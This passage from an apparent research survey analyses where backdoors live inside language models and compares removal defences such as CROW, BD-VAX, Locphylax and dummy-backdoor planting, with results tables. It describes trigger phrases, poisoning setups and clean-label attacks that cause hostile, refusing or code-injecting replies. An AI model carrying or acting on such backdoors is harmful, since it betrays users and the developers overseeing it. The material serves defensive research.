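The layer made a large difference. For the jailbreak backdoor in Llama-2, adding the vector worked best at layer 5 and subtracting it worked best at layer 16. After layer 27, neither had much effect on any of the backdoors. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR to find the best layer, and a low ASR can be misleading anyway. In the independent reproduction, intervening at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR for the refusal backdoor but produced far fewer good answers than intervening at layer 11.

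The best layer for an intervention also doesn't show where the backdoor arises. The vector for the refusal backdoor includes the output of the head in layer 30, so adding it at layer 5 supplies that output 25 layers early. The results show where the model responds to the vector, which may not be where the model normally produces the signal.

### Poisoned weights spread over many MLP blocks

Li and Kim edited weights instead of activations. They took a poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers (they call them blocks), and undid the poisoned training in selected parts by removing the update

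ΔW = W_poisoned − W_original

Removing the updates from all the attention modules left the backdoor intact, but removing them from all the MLPs eliminated it. When the MLP updates were removed only from consecutive blocks, it took at least 12 blocks to eliminate the backdoor, or four to six if the attention updates were removed too. Moving the MLP updates to different blocks didn't disable the backdoor.

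Li and Kim conclude that many MLP blocks redundantly store the association between trigger and behaviour, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal. They also say that any single block can activate the backdoor, which is hard to reconcile with their own finding that the backdoor stops working once they clear 12 blocks, even though 20 poisoned ones remain. They report these tests only as "persists" or "eliminated", without attack success rates, so a much weaker backdoor might still count as persisting.

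Attention mattered more in Mistral-7B. There, Li and Kim's repair method suppressed 40% of the MLP channels in a small set of added weights, along with some attention heads, and then fine-tuned the model. The attack success rate for hostile replies fell from 100% to 53.3% after suppressing two heads and to 8.1% after suppressing eight.

### Removing one backdoor among eight

If different backdoors use the same parts of a model, removing one might weaken the others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Two switched the language, two changed the sentiment, two changed the letter case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time.

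In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone did not suppress it. Only the fixed-sentence backdoors kept working almost perfectly when the researchers removed other kinds.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the output of every attention head and MLP at the last token. If d_c(A) is the average change in component c caused by removal A, the distance between two removals is

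distance(A, B) = Σ_c |d_c(A) − d_c(B)|

Removing one backdoor tended to suppress another when the distance between their separate removals was small. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. A small distance means that both removals changed the same components by similar amounts, so the two backdoors probably depend on some shared components. Because the distance is a sum, it doesn't show which layers contain those components, and changes of the same size could still have different directions. All eight triggers also had the same form, so part of the effect may be that the model learned to ignore strings of rare words.

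Yu and colleagues also found fixed sentences difficult to remove. In both models, their fixed-refusal backdoor survived the removal of 32 heads better than the other backdoors did. Bouger and colleagues suggest that such backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. A defender who tests a method only on backdoors that change the language or sentiment may therefore overestimate how well it works.

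### Do these findings conflict?

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Where they found the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | GPT-2 Medium | Module outputs | ASR | Early MLPs |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Head outputs and one hidden state | ASR and probability of the attacker's reply | A few attention heads |
| Li and Kim | Llama-2-7B | Weight updates | Whether the backdoor still works | MLPs in many layers |
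| Kulumba and colleagues | Gaperon-8B | Hidden states and module outputs | Preference for French in the next token | Early attention heads, then the last MLP |
| Lasnier and colleagues | Gaperon, three sizes | Hidden states and head outputs | Probability of the first French or German token | Early layers, and heads shared with ordinary language choice |

Yu and colleagues point to attention and Li and Kim point to MLPs, but their findings seem to conflict mostly because the two teams removed different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head does, including what it learned before the poisoning, while removing its weight update undoes only the poisoned training. An ordinary head can already copy "Current year: 2024" to later tokens, so a backdoor may rely on the head without the poisoning having to change it. Yu and colleagues also scored only attention heads, so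 their method could not have identified an MLP.

The same distinction helps explain why Lamparth and Reuel found early layers more important than Li and Kim did. Replacing an early MLP's output also removes ordinary processing that later layers depend on, which is why replacing the first MLP's output made the text incoherent. Differences in model size and backdoor strength may also matter.

One plausible common account is that attention carries the trigger's signal to the tokens where the model makes its decisions, and MLPs turn it into the attacker's behaviour, but this doesn't settle which layers matter. Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the final step to one MLP, while Li and Kim find the association spread over many. Results can differ even for the same trigger in the same model. In Gaperon-8B, Kulumba and colleagues found the largest attention effect at layer 17, although the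 effect varied widely between prompts. The heads that stood out for Lasnier and colleagues included three in layers 27 and 30. In Qwen2.5-3B, according to a summary by Bouger and colleagues, Baker and Babu-Saheer found signs of backdoors mainly in the deeper layers. A defender can't safely reuse a layer number from one model in another.

### What redundancy means for an edit at one layer

Suppose each of 32 MLP blocks adds 1 to the score of a malicious reply, and the model gives that reply if the score exceeds 20. Clearing 11 blocks leaves a score of 21, so the backdoor still works, while clearing 12 leaves 20 and disables it, as in Li and Kim's experiment. Now suppose a defender leaves the weights alone and edits one hidden state, erasing whatever the blocks have added so far. An edit after layer 5 doesn't disable the backdoor, because the 27 later blocks still add 27, but an edit after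 layer 16 does, because the later blocks add only 16.

If the edit also removes the trigger's signal, the later blocks have nothing to respond to. Even an edit after layer 5 would then be enough, unless heads in higher layers copy the signal from other tokens again. An edit at one layer could therefore work despite redundant storage, but it has to remove the signal after the heads have gathered it and before too many blocks have acted on it. The single-layer results of Kulumba and colleagues suggest that this is possible for at least one backdoor.

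Redundancy is a bigger problem for clipping each MLP's output separately because, as with the chessboard trigger, each output can stay within its bound while the total determines the result. A bound on the hidden state, which holds the running total, could catch this, but it would have to leave intact the massive activations that also occur there.

### Practical choices

Editing several layers reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one. However, each change to the hidden state carries forward to later layers, so subtracting a vector at ten layers removes it ten times. Clamping the hidden state's component along the vector avoids this, because each clamp removes only the excess added since the previous clamp.

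Yu and colleagues averaged attention-head outputs at the last prompt token. Qin, Hua and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in the user's prompt, which suits a conceptual trigger with no fixed position. They wanted to find an unknown trigger from a known malicious reply. In a model trained to refuse anything related to fruit, they computed how the hidden states of harmless prompts would have to change to make the refusal more likely. The two internal features that best matched this change concerned fruit and harvests. The method failed on more realistic tests, and its results depended on the layer. When they tried to recover the concept of Mars from the reply "Phobos and Deimos", a related feature ranked in the top ten at layer 16 but not at layer 8 or 24.

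Averaging over the prompt also dilutes a short trigger. If the activations at nine tokens of a 300-token prompt shift by 10, the average shifts by only 0.3. Averaging over the reply's tokens would avoid this when the whole reply is malicious, but it would mix the trigger's signal with the content of the reply. For a backdoor that makes the model reply in French, subtracting such an average could make the model worse at writing French on request. None of these studies tested a vector averaged over replies.

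A constant edit changes every reply, including those to clean prompts. Yu and colleagues subtract a vector but report the results only for triggered prompts, so the effect on clean prompts is unclear. A conditional edit, as in BadActs, acts only when a detector finds something abnormal, but checking every token of a long reply would cause many false alarms.

Checking once, at the last prompt token, avoids this. But the defender would have to check again whenever new text arrives, such as another message or a retrieved web page, because it could contain the trigger. If an edit starts partway through a reply, the cache already holds unedited keys and values for the prompt and the reply so far. The defender can recompute them with the edit in place, which takes time, or leave them, in which case later tokens will still attend to them.

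## Does keeping hidden states consistent across layers remove a backdoor?

A defender who edits hidden states while a model runs must choose which layers and tokens to edit, often without any prompts that contain the trigger to guide the choice. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024; published at ICML 2025) avoids this choice by retraining the model so that no layer abruptly changes the direction of a hidden state.

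### Turning an observation into a loss

Min and colleagues observed that hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer on clean prompts, while a trigger causes abrupt changes. They measure smoothness by the cosine similarity of consecutive hidden states. If h_(ℓ,t) is the hidden state of token t after layer ℓ, the consistency loss is

C = mean over ℓ and t of [1 − cos(h_(ℓ,t), h_(ℓ−1,t))]

A hidden state that turns by 8° from one layer to the next contributes about 0.01, and one that turns by 90° contributes 1.

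The defender has only clean text, where the changes are already fairly smooth. CROW therefore disturbs the text artificially. It works on the input embeddings e, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and shifts every coordinate by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the loss:

e′ = e + ε · sign(∇_e C)

For example, suppose an embedding starts with (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient there is (0.03, −0.4). With ε = 0.1, the shifted embedding starts with (0.6, −0.3). The shifted embeddings don't correspond to any words, but they stand in for the unknown trigger by causing the kind of abrupt change that a trigger is supposed to cause.

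The full objective is

total loss = (language-modelling loss on e) + α · C(e′)

The first term keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, and α sets how much consistency matters. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run a batch of clean text through the model and compute C.
2. Use the gradient of C to shift the embeddings.
3. Run the shifted embeddings through the model and compute C again.
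4. Change the weights to reduce the total loss.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026), which uses CROW as a baseline, lists CROW's original settings as ε = 0.1, α = 5.5 and 100 clean samples. CROW trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model's frozen ones, and finishes in minutes on a single GPU.

CROW uses activations only as a training signal, while BadActs learns from them and then checks and clips them whenever the model runs. The model CROW repairs has different weights but runs normally, so there are no thresholds, no false alarms and no unedited keys left in the cache. But the repair affects every reply, including replies to clean prompts. The defender also needs access to the hidden states during training. Li and Kim left CROW out of their tests of a defender who can train an adapter but can't see the model's activations.

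### Does a smooth layer amplify less?

In Min and colleagues' explanation of CROW, a trigger makes a small difference in the early layers, and later layers amplify it until it controls the output. According to the plain-language summary of *CROW* on the conference website, the loss prevents this amplification by making each layer behave "almost isometrically". An exact isometry would preserve distances, so two hidden states that are 1 apart before the layer would still be 1 apart after it.

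The argument is that if a layer barely changes a hidden state's direction, and normalization keeps the state's length nearly constant, then the layer barely moves the state. Such a layer should not be able to amplify the difference between two hidden states much.

That last inference doesn't always hold, because the loss measures how far a layer moves the hidden states it receives in training, while amplification depends on how differently the layer moves two nearby states. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, s − 5), where s is the strength of some feature of the trigger, and the layer adds 100 times the result to one coordinate of the hidden state. On clean text, s never exceeds 1, so the neuron outputs 0 and doesn't affect the loss. When the trigger raises s to 6, the layer adds 100 to that coordinate. The neurons that Liu and colleagues pruned from image classifiers were of this type.

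The shifted embeddings are supposed to expose such neurons, but they help here only if the shift raises s above 5. Otherwise, the neuron's output and gradient are both zero, so training gets no signal to change it. The size of the shift is also somewhat arbitrary. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 0.1 in each has a total length of 6.4, however long the embedding is, so the same ε could be a slight disturbance in one model and much larger than the embeddings in another.

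A weaker version of the claim does hold if the layer is smooth on triggered text as well. Let δ be the difference that the trigger makes to a hidden state h, and suppose the layer F moves both h and h + δ by at most η. Then

‖F(h + δ) − F(h)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + 2η

Each layer can add at most 2η to the difference between clean and triggered hidden states, but these additions accumulate. A cosine similarity of 0.99 between consecutive layers allows a turn of 8.1°. A 32-layer model has 31 steps between consecutive layers, and 31 such turns in the same direction add up to 251°, more than the 180° needed to reverse a vector. Clean and triggered hidden states could therefore end up pointing in opposite directions even if every pair of consecutive layers had a similarity of 0.99.

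The loss also penalizes one large turn much more than many small turns that add up to the same angle. If a trigger turns a hidden state by 90° at one layer, it adds 1/31, or about 0.032, to that token's average loss. If it turns the state by 2.9° at each of the 31 steps, the loss rises by only 0.0013, about 25 times less. Li and Kim found that poisoned training spreads a backdoor over many MLP blocks in Llama-2. CROW may therefore have difficulty with such a backdoor, as caps do with the chessboard trigger, which moves many neurons slightly. In principle, training could even reduce the loss by spreading the backdoor's effect over more layers instead of removing it.

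### Does normalization fix the length of hidden states?

Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. A layer that multiplied every hidden state by 10 would have zero consistency loss, although it would make every difference between hidden states ten times as large. The theory therefore depends on normalization to keep the lengths within a narrow band.

In most current language models, normalization rescales only the copy of the hidden state that each attention or MLP module reads, so nothing returns the residual stream itself to a standard length. Gemma models also normalize the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, as *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) points out, but this limits the size of each addition, not of the total. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B show how much the stream's length can change.

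A reasonable reply to this objection is to restate the theory in terms of the hidden state's direction alone. Direction matters more than length because every module reads a normalized copy of the hidden state, so multiplying the whole state by 10 doesn't change what the next module reads. The restated theory would still have to account for small changes in direction that add up across layers.

### What one huge coordinate does to the loss

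Suppose two consecutive hidden states of a token both have the value 1,000 in one coordinate. The other 4,095 coordinates have a magnitude of 1, and their values after the layer are unrelated to their values before it. The products of the unrelated values roughly cancel, so

cos ≈ 1,000² / (1,000² + 4,095) ≈ 0.996

The consistency loss for this step is only about 0.004, even though the layer has replaced all but one of the coordinates. Without the shared coordinate, the loss would be about 1.

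Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so this blind spot affects little of a long text. Outlier features have a milder effect, but they are large at many tokens. If six coordinates stay at −60 and the other 4,090 change as before, the cosine similarity is 0.84 and the loss is 0.16 instead of 1.

A massive activation also causes the opposite error at the layer where it first appears. Even in harmless text, the hidden state turns by nearly 90° toward the affected coordinate, then turns again when a late layer cancels the value. Both steps have a loss close to 1, so CROW's training discourages a process that LLaMA models depend on. This may contribute to the damage CROW does to a model's writing. Leaving the few extreme coordinates out of the cosine would remove both errors.

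### Results in the original experiments

Min and colleagues tested CROW on five models: the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and two sizes of CodeLlama. They used the five attacks that recent papers share, including BadNets, plus code injection. In one of the best results, 100 clean samples were enough to cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 65% to 0.53% for the BadNets backdoor that makes Llama-2-7B write hostile replies. Backdoors that make the model refuse requests were harder to remove, and the attack that combines three trigger phrases (CTBA) still succeeded 25% of the time on Llama-2-13B.

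CROW scored 3.80 on MT-Bench, a test in which a language model grades replies in a conversation out of 10, compared with 5.35 for plain fine-tuning on clean text. These scores are less reassuring than the conference summary, which says that the repaired models remain as helpful as before on everyday tasks.

Some loss of quality is unsurprising, because the consistency loss reaches zero only if no layer changes the direction of any hidden state, and a model like that could hardly compute anything. The language-modelling term has to keep the model from this extreme using only 100 samples.

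### The rerun at ordinary learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. CROW uses 0.001, while Li and Kim give the usual range for LoRA adapters as 0.0001 to 0.0002. AdamW, a common optimiser, moves a weight by very roughly the learning rate at each step, so over 60 steps a rate of 0.001 could move a weight by up to about 0.06, compared with 0.012 at 0.0002. The higher rate might simply overwrite the backdoor, along with other things the model has learned.

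Li and Kim reran CROW on adapters at the usual learning rates, and the attack success rate stayed relatively high. They then fine-tuned on the same clean data at a learning rate of 0.001 without the consistency loss, and the attack success rate fell markedly. They conclude that a substantial part of CROW's benefit comes from its learning rate. They give no figures for either experiment, so it's unclear how much the consistency loss contributes.

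Their main experiments do have figures, but in a different setting, where they trained all the model's weights on 200 clean samples at a learning rate of 0.00001. The table shows the ASR in percent, averaged over five attacks, except for code injection, which has only one. Quantization is to 4 bits, with no training.

| Behaviour | Model | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Quantization | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
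| Hostile replies | Llama-2-7B | 28.2 | 30.0 | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| Hostile replies | Llama-2-13B | 52.4 | 52.2 | 42.9 | 24.5 |
| Hostile replies | Mistral-7B | 57.8 | 45.5 | 44.8 | 40.3 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-7B | 82.0 | 82.7 | 43.6 | 51.4 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-13B | 84.8 | 87.8 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| Code injection | CodeLlama-7B | 67.4 | 64.1 | 30.1 | 24.4 |
| Code injection | CodeLlama-13B | 76.3 | 71.2 | 36.7 | 25.3 |

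Li and Kim argue from these results that CROW is unreliable, and they are right about refusal. After CROW, the refusal attacks still succeeded more than half the time on the smaller model and more than two thirds of the time on the larger one. Simply rounding the weights worked slightly better. CROW's effect also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. On Mistral-7B, it cut the ASR of one sentiment attack from 74.2% to 13.0% but left BadNets at 97.5%.

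The same table contains evidence in CROW's favour that Li and Kim don't discuss. Plain fine-tuning on the same data at the same low learning rate hardly weakened most of the backdoors. CROW did better in every row, often by a wide margin. The learning rate can't explain that difference, so the consistency loss (or the shifted embeddings that come with it) seems to weaken backdoors, though not enough at this learning rate.

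The gap between the two papers is large for individual attacks. For BadNets with hostile replies on Llama-2-7B, Li and Kim measured an ASR of 21.1% after CROW, compared with 0.53% in the original paper. For CTBA refusal on Llama-2-13B, they measured 66.2%, compared with 25%. Li and Kim also trained all the weights instead of an adapter, used twice as many clean samples and planted their own backdoors, so the lower rate may not explain the whole gap.

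CROW did less damage in their rerun. The model with the BadNets backdoor scored 5.54 on MT-Bench after CROW and 5.76 after plain fine-tuning, compared with 6.27 for the original, unpoisoned model. This fits the idea that the high learning rate lowers ASR but makes the model's writing worse.

Min and colleagues don't respond to these findings because they last revised their paper in June 2025, nine months before Li and Kim posted theirs.

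### CROW at its own learning rate on newer models

A third test, by Kim and colleagues, is useful because they ran CROW as its developers recommend, on an adapter with 100 clean samples and a learning rate of 0.001. They planted six backdoors in each of two newer models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The code-injection backdoors make the model insert a secret key into a program. Every backdoor worked at least 97.5% of the time before any defence. The table shows the ASR afterwards, in percent.

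| Behaviour | Trigger | Gemma: plain fine-tuning | Gemma: CROW | Qwen: plain fine-tuning | Qwen: CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies | "BadMagic" | 22.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Hostile replies | A phrase giving the year | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | "BadMagic" | 100.0 | 24.5 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Refusal | A phrase giving the year | 100.0 | 1.5 | 99.5 | 93.5 |
| Code injection | "BadMagic" | 98.0 | 2.5 | 98.5 | 95.5 |
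| Code injection | A phrase giving the year | 95.0 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 87.0 |

CROW removed most of the backdoors from Gemma, with an average ASR of 5.0%. On Qwen, the average was 63.3%, barely better than the 65.4% for plain fine-tuning, so a high learning rate is not enough to make CROW work. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the learning rate and the consistency loss, because Kim and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0002.

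CROW may have failed on Qwen partly because of how the models were trained. On clean prompts, it hardly changed the output of the two Qwen models with refusal backdoors, and the KL divergence from the backdoored model was less than 0.05 per token. Plain fine-tuning used a fifth of the learning rate, but its divergence averaged 0.57 across the hostile-reply and refusal backdoors. Kim and colleagues also trained the two model families in different number formats, after numerical failures with Gemma, and kept α at 5.5 for every sentiment and refusal backdoor. A larger α might have worked better on Qwen's refusal backdoors.

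CROW succeeded on Gemma, but it lowered the models' scores on general tests by an average of 14.8% relative to the backdoored models. The table shows one case, the Gemma model that refuses requests containing "BadMagic".

| Measure (%) | Before | Plain fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 56.8 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 63.2 | 66.9 | 36.9 |
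| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 70.6 | 71.2 | 42.7 |
| Harmful replies to harmful requests | 6.8 | 14.6 | 42.1 |

The multiple-choice score fell by only three points, while the scores on mathematics and instruction following fell by more than 25. In the multiple-choice test, the model only has to rank a few given answers. The other two tests require it to write a long, correct reply, in which errors can build up from token to token. A defender who checked the repaired model only on multiple-choice questions would miss most of the damage.

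The increase in harmful replies is at least as serious. In this model, CROW reduced a backdoor that causes unwanted refusals, but the model also answered far more requests it should refuse. The harmful-reply rate also rose, from 23.1% to 54.3%, in the Gemma model whose backdoor inserts a key after "BadMagic" rather than causing refusals.

### Reruns with other settings

Other papers from 2026 use CROW as a baseline under different conditions, which makes their results hard to compare. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) runs CROW with a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the original, and raises α to 10. Li and Kim's adapter experiments suggest that CROW would perform poorly at that rate, although the larger α might compensate.

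*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reruns CROW on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. It describes CROW's loss as a penalty on differences between the hidden states of the fine-tuned model and the original model, but CROW compares neighbouring layers within one model. If the code matches the paper's description, the experiment tests a different method. The original model here is the backdoored one, so this penalty would tend to preserve the backdoor.

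### Backdoors without a wrong answer in the training data

Most of these tests use poisoned examples that pair the trigger with an output that is wrong for the prompt. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the output the attacker wants. For example, to make a model label news as sport, the attacker inserts the trigger into genuine sports articles and leaves their labels unchanged, so a person checking the data would find no false labels.

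*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares attacks with wrong outputs and clean-label attacks on instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The triggers are rare tokens, phrases and writing styles, and the tasks include news topics and film reviews. After CROW, attacks with wrong outputs succeeded 6% to 18% of the time, compared with 63% to 94% for clean-label attacks. For news topics, CROW reduced the success rates of one set of clean-label attacks from 97.9% to 85.8%, from 99.9% to 88.1% and from 94.6% to 91.0%.

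CROW's premise may explain this. When the attacker pairs a trigger with a wrong output, the model has to override the evidence in the rest of the text, which could produce the abrupt change that CROW penalises. In clean-label training, the rest of the text already fits the label, so the model can learn the trigger as further evidence for it. The trigger's effect may then build up through the layers as smoothly as that of an ordinary word such as "goalkeeper". BEEAR, another defence that fine-tunes the model, had almost the same weakness on the news task, where clean-label attacks still succeeded 87% to 91% of the time, so the problem isn't specific to the consistency loss.

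## What do removal methods built for generative models assume instead?

BadActs assumes that a defender can describe normal activations and list every possible label. Neither is realistic for a model that writes free text, so newer removal methods make assumptions about the backdoor instead. Several assume that different backdoors use the same parts of a model, so a defender can plant their own backdoor and learn from it or remove it. Others compare two settings in which the backdoor differs in strength, or require the defender to know the trigger.

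### Planting backdoors to find the weights they share

BD-VAX, the repair method that Li and Kim built on their ablations, assumes that training any association between a trigger and a behaviour changes many of the same MLP channels. A channel is one neuron in the longer list inside the MLP, together with its incoming and outgoing weights. The method has five steps:

1. Take 500 clean instructions with their replies, and make a poisoned copy of each with an invented trigger and a malicious reply.
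2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspicious model on the clean and poisoned examples, and another copy on the clean examples alone. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's.
3. Repeat with other data, triggers and replies to get six differences, Δ_1 to Δ_6.
4. Score every channel by how much these differences affect it, and reset the channels with the highest scores.
5. Fine-tune the model on about 200 clean samples to restore its writing.

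The subtraction cancels whatever the two copies have in common, including the effect of the clean data and most of the unknown backdoor. The defender therefore doesn't need a clean version of the model. The score of channel j is

s_j = mean over i of ‖Δ_(i,j)‖ + λ · mean over pairs i, k of max{0, cos(Δ_(i,j), Δ_(k,j))}

The first term is large if poisoning changes the channel a lot, and the second is large if different backdoors change it in the same direction. Li and Kim reset 3% of the channels in Llama-2-7B and 8% in Llama-2-13B. When the defender can change only a LoRA adapter, Li and Kim set 35% to 40% of the adapter's channels to zero. The table shows the average ASR in percent.

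| Behaviour | Model | No defence | BD-VAX on all weights | BD-VAX on an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile replies | Llama-2-7B | 28.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Hostile replies | Llama-2-13B | 52.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Hostile replies | Mistral-7B | 57.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-7B | 82.0 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Refusal | Llama-2-13B | 84.8 | 26.5 | 12.9 |
| Code injection | CodeLlama-7B | 67.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
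| Code injection | CodeLlama-13B | 76.3 | 3.2 | 6.1 |

These rates are much lower than those after CROW in the same experiments. The repair also did little extra damage, with a repaired Llama-2-7B scoring 5.68 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.76 after plain fine-tuning.

The choice of channels matters. When Li and Kim zeroed randomly chosen adapter channels and then fine-tuned, refusal attacks on Llama-2-7B still succeeded 65.4% of the time, compared with 10.8% for BD-VAX. Using several planted backdoors also helps. The BadNets refusal attack succeeded 40.9% of the time with one planted backdoor and 10.7% with six.

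The evidence that different backdoors change these channels in the same direction is weaker. Scoring channels only by the size of their changes left an ASR of 10.3%, about the same as the full score, while scoring them only by agreement in direction left 77.0%. Including agreement in the score still seems to spare some useful channels, since the full score gave slightly better results on ordinary tasks than size alone.

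The planted backdoors can also be very similar to the one they are meant to reveal. In Li and Kim's illustration, the attacker's trigger "BadMagic" produces "You are stupid!", while the defender's triggers "PurpleWolf" and "RedGhost" produce "You are garbage!" and "You are trash!". Their transfer test showed that channels chosen using hostile replies do little against a refusal backdoor.

Kim and colleagues tested BD-VAX on a harder case, planting triggers and replies that differed from those of the attacks. After BD-VAX, the average ASR over six attacks was 37.6% on Gemma-3-4B and 27.8% on Qwen3-4B, with large differences between attacks. Plain fine-tuning, with half as many clean samples, left it at 69.3% and 65.4%. BD-VAX therefore seems to remove something that dissimilar backdoors share, but to be far less effective than the original results suggest.

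### Planting backdoors that absorb the unknown one

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), relies on new backdoors drawing the old one toward them, so it doesn't need backdoors to share components from the start.

The defender trains the suspicious model to give a neutral reply, "What can I say", whenever the input contains either of two invented triggers. An extra loss pulls the final-layer hidden states for the two triggers together:

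L_cluster = mean over inputs with trigger 1 of (‖h − μ_1‖² + ‖h − μ_2‖²)
+ mean over inputs with trigger 2 of (‖h − μ_1‖² + ‖h − μ_2‖²)

Here h is the hidden state for one input, and μ_1 and μ_2 are the averages for the two triggers. The defender then fine-tunes the model to respond normally to inputs containing the planted triggers.

In one example, a poisoned Llama-3-8B answered a film-review question with "Aha, negative" when the prompt contained "Current year 2024". After the defender planted the new backdoors, the attacker's trigger also produced "What can I say", although the defender had never trained the model on that trigger. After the final stage, the model answered "Negative".

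Lin and colleagues tested their method on word, phrase and long-passage triggers. It cut the average ASR on film reviews from 95.6% to 5.9% for Mistral-7B, from 95.0% to 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 99.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. Plain fine-tuning left the averages at 41.5%, 90.3% and 89.6%, respectively. The method was weaker on harmful requests with a syntactic trigger, where the attack still succeeded 23.1% of the time.

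Their first evidence for the gathering effect is a set of two-dimensional plots in which inputs with old and new triggers lie close together at the last layer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final hidden state determines the next word. Inputs that all lead to "What can I say" should therefore have similar final states even if the model reaches them in different ways. The plots show very different patterns in the middle layers.

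A test on attention heads provides stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues made one head at a time spread its attention evenly, and measured how much this weakened the attacker's trigger. In one model, disrupting a head in layer 5 or 11 cut the trigger's attack success rate by 97% before they planted new backdoors, but by only about 20% afterwards. For a head in layer 7, the reduction rose from 19% to 96%. Planting new backdoors seems to have rerouted the old one through different layers.

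### Planting and removing one dummy backdoor

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* simplifies the idea further. The defender plants one backdoor with the same objective as the unknown one, then trains it away and expects the unknown one to disappear too. In the main experiments, the objective is a jailbreak, in which the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.

When someone else has already trained the model, the defender fine-tunes it in two stages. The first stage uses 200 harmful requests that contain the trigger "BadMagic", paired with harmful replies, and 200 requests without the trigger, paired with refusals. The second uses 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with refusals. The two stages took less than nine minutes in total on one GPU, whereas BD-VAX needs twelve training runs before its repair begins.

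The table shows ASR in percent on Llama-3.1-8B. Plain fine-tuning here means training on harmful requests paired with refusals, without planting a backdoor.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | CROW | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 2.0 |

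The model's MT-Bench scores didn't fall, although those of Mistral-7B fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. The method also did well when the trigger makes the model answer mathematics problems wrongly. After Llama-3.1-8B lost the dummy backdoor, its accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% without a trigger. This is one of the few tests on generated text that measure whether the model gives the right answer again, as source accuracy does for classifiers.

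To support the assumption of a shared mechanism, the paper measures the average change that each trigger makes to the last token's hidden state. In the middle and later layers, two triggers of the same type changed it in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Similar replies don't fully explain these results, because an optimised jailbreak suffix, which works without a backdoor, produced replies with nearly the same meaning but had a less similar effect on the hidden states. That comparison used only 16 prompts.

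A larger problem is that these similarities come from models trained on both backdoors at once, so they don't show how similar two backdoors would be if an attacker and a defender trained them at different times. Some of the dummy triggers also worked before the defender had planted them. "BadMagic" produced harmful replies to 33% of requests in the Llama model whose backdoor used the random string, compared with 5% without any trigger. The rate was 86% for requests rewritten in the style of the Bible. The Bible style may weaken the model's refusals by itself, in which case training against it would be ordinary safety training.

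### Looking for shared features

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compare backdoors that they trained separately. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Adding a feature's direction to the hidden state strengthens that feature, and subtracting the direction weakens it.

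Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same triggered prompts through a clean Qwen3-8B and through versions with different backdoors, then ranked the features by how much their average activation differed. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three source backdoors. They then suppressed each of these five in turn, for the source backdoors and for four others not used to choose the features. The table shows the reduction in ASR, in percent.

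| Backdoor | Role | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Source | 98 | 89 | 98 | 16 | 56 |
| Fixed threatening message | Source | 100 | 97 | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Password lock | Source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | New | 0 | 100 | 44 | 68 | 30 |
| Harmful advice for one country | New | 14 | 81 | 79 | 8 | 65 |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | New | 0 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
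| Wrong sentiment, by weight editing | New | 22 | 5 | 42 | 7 | 3 |

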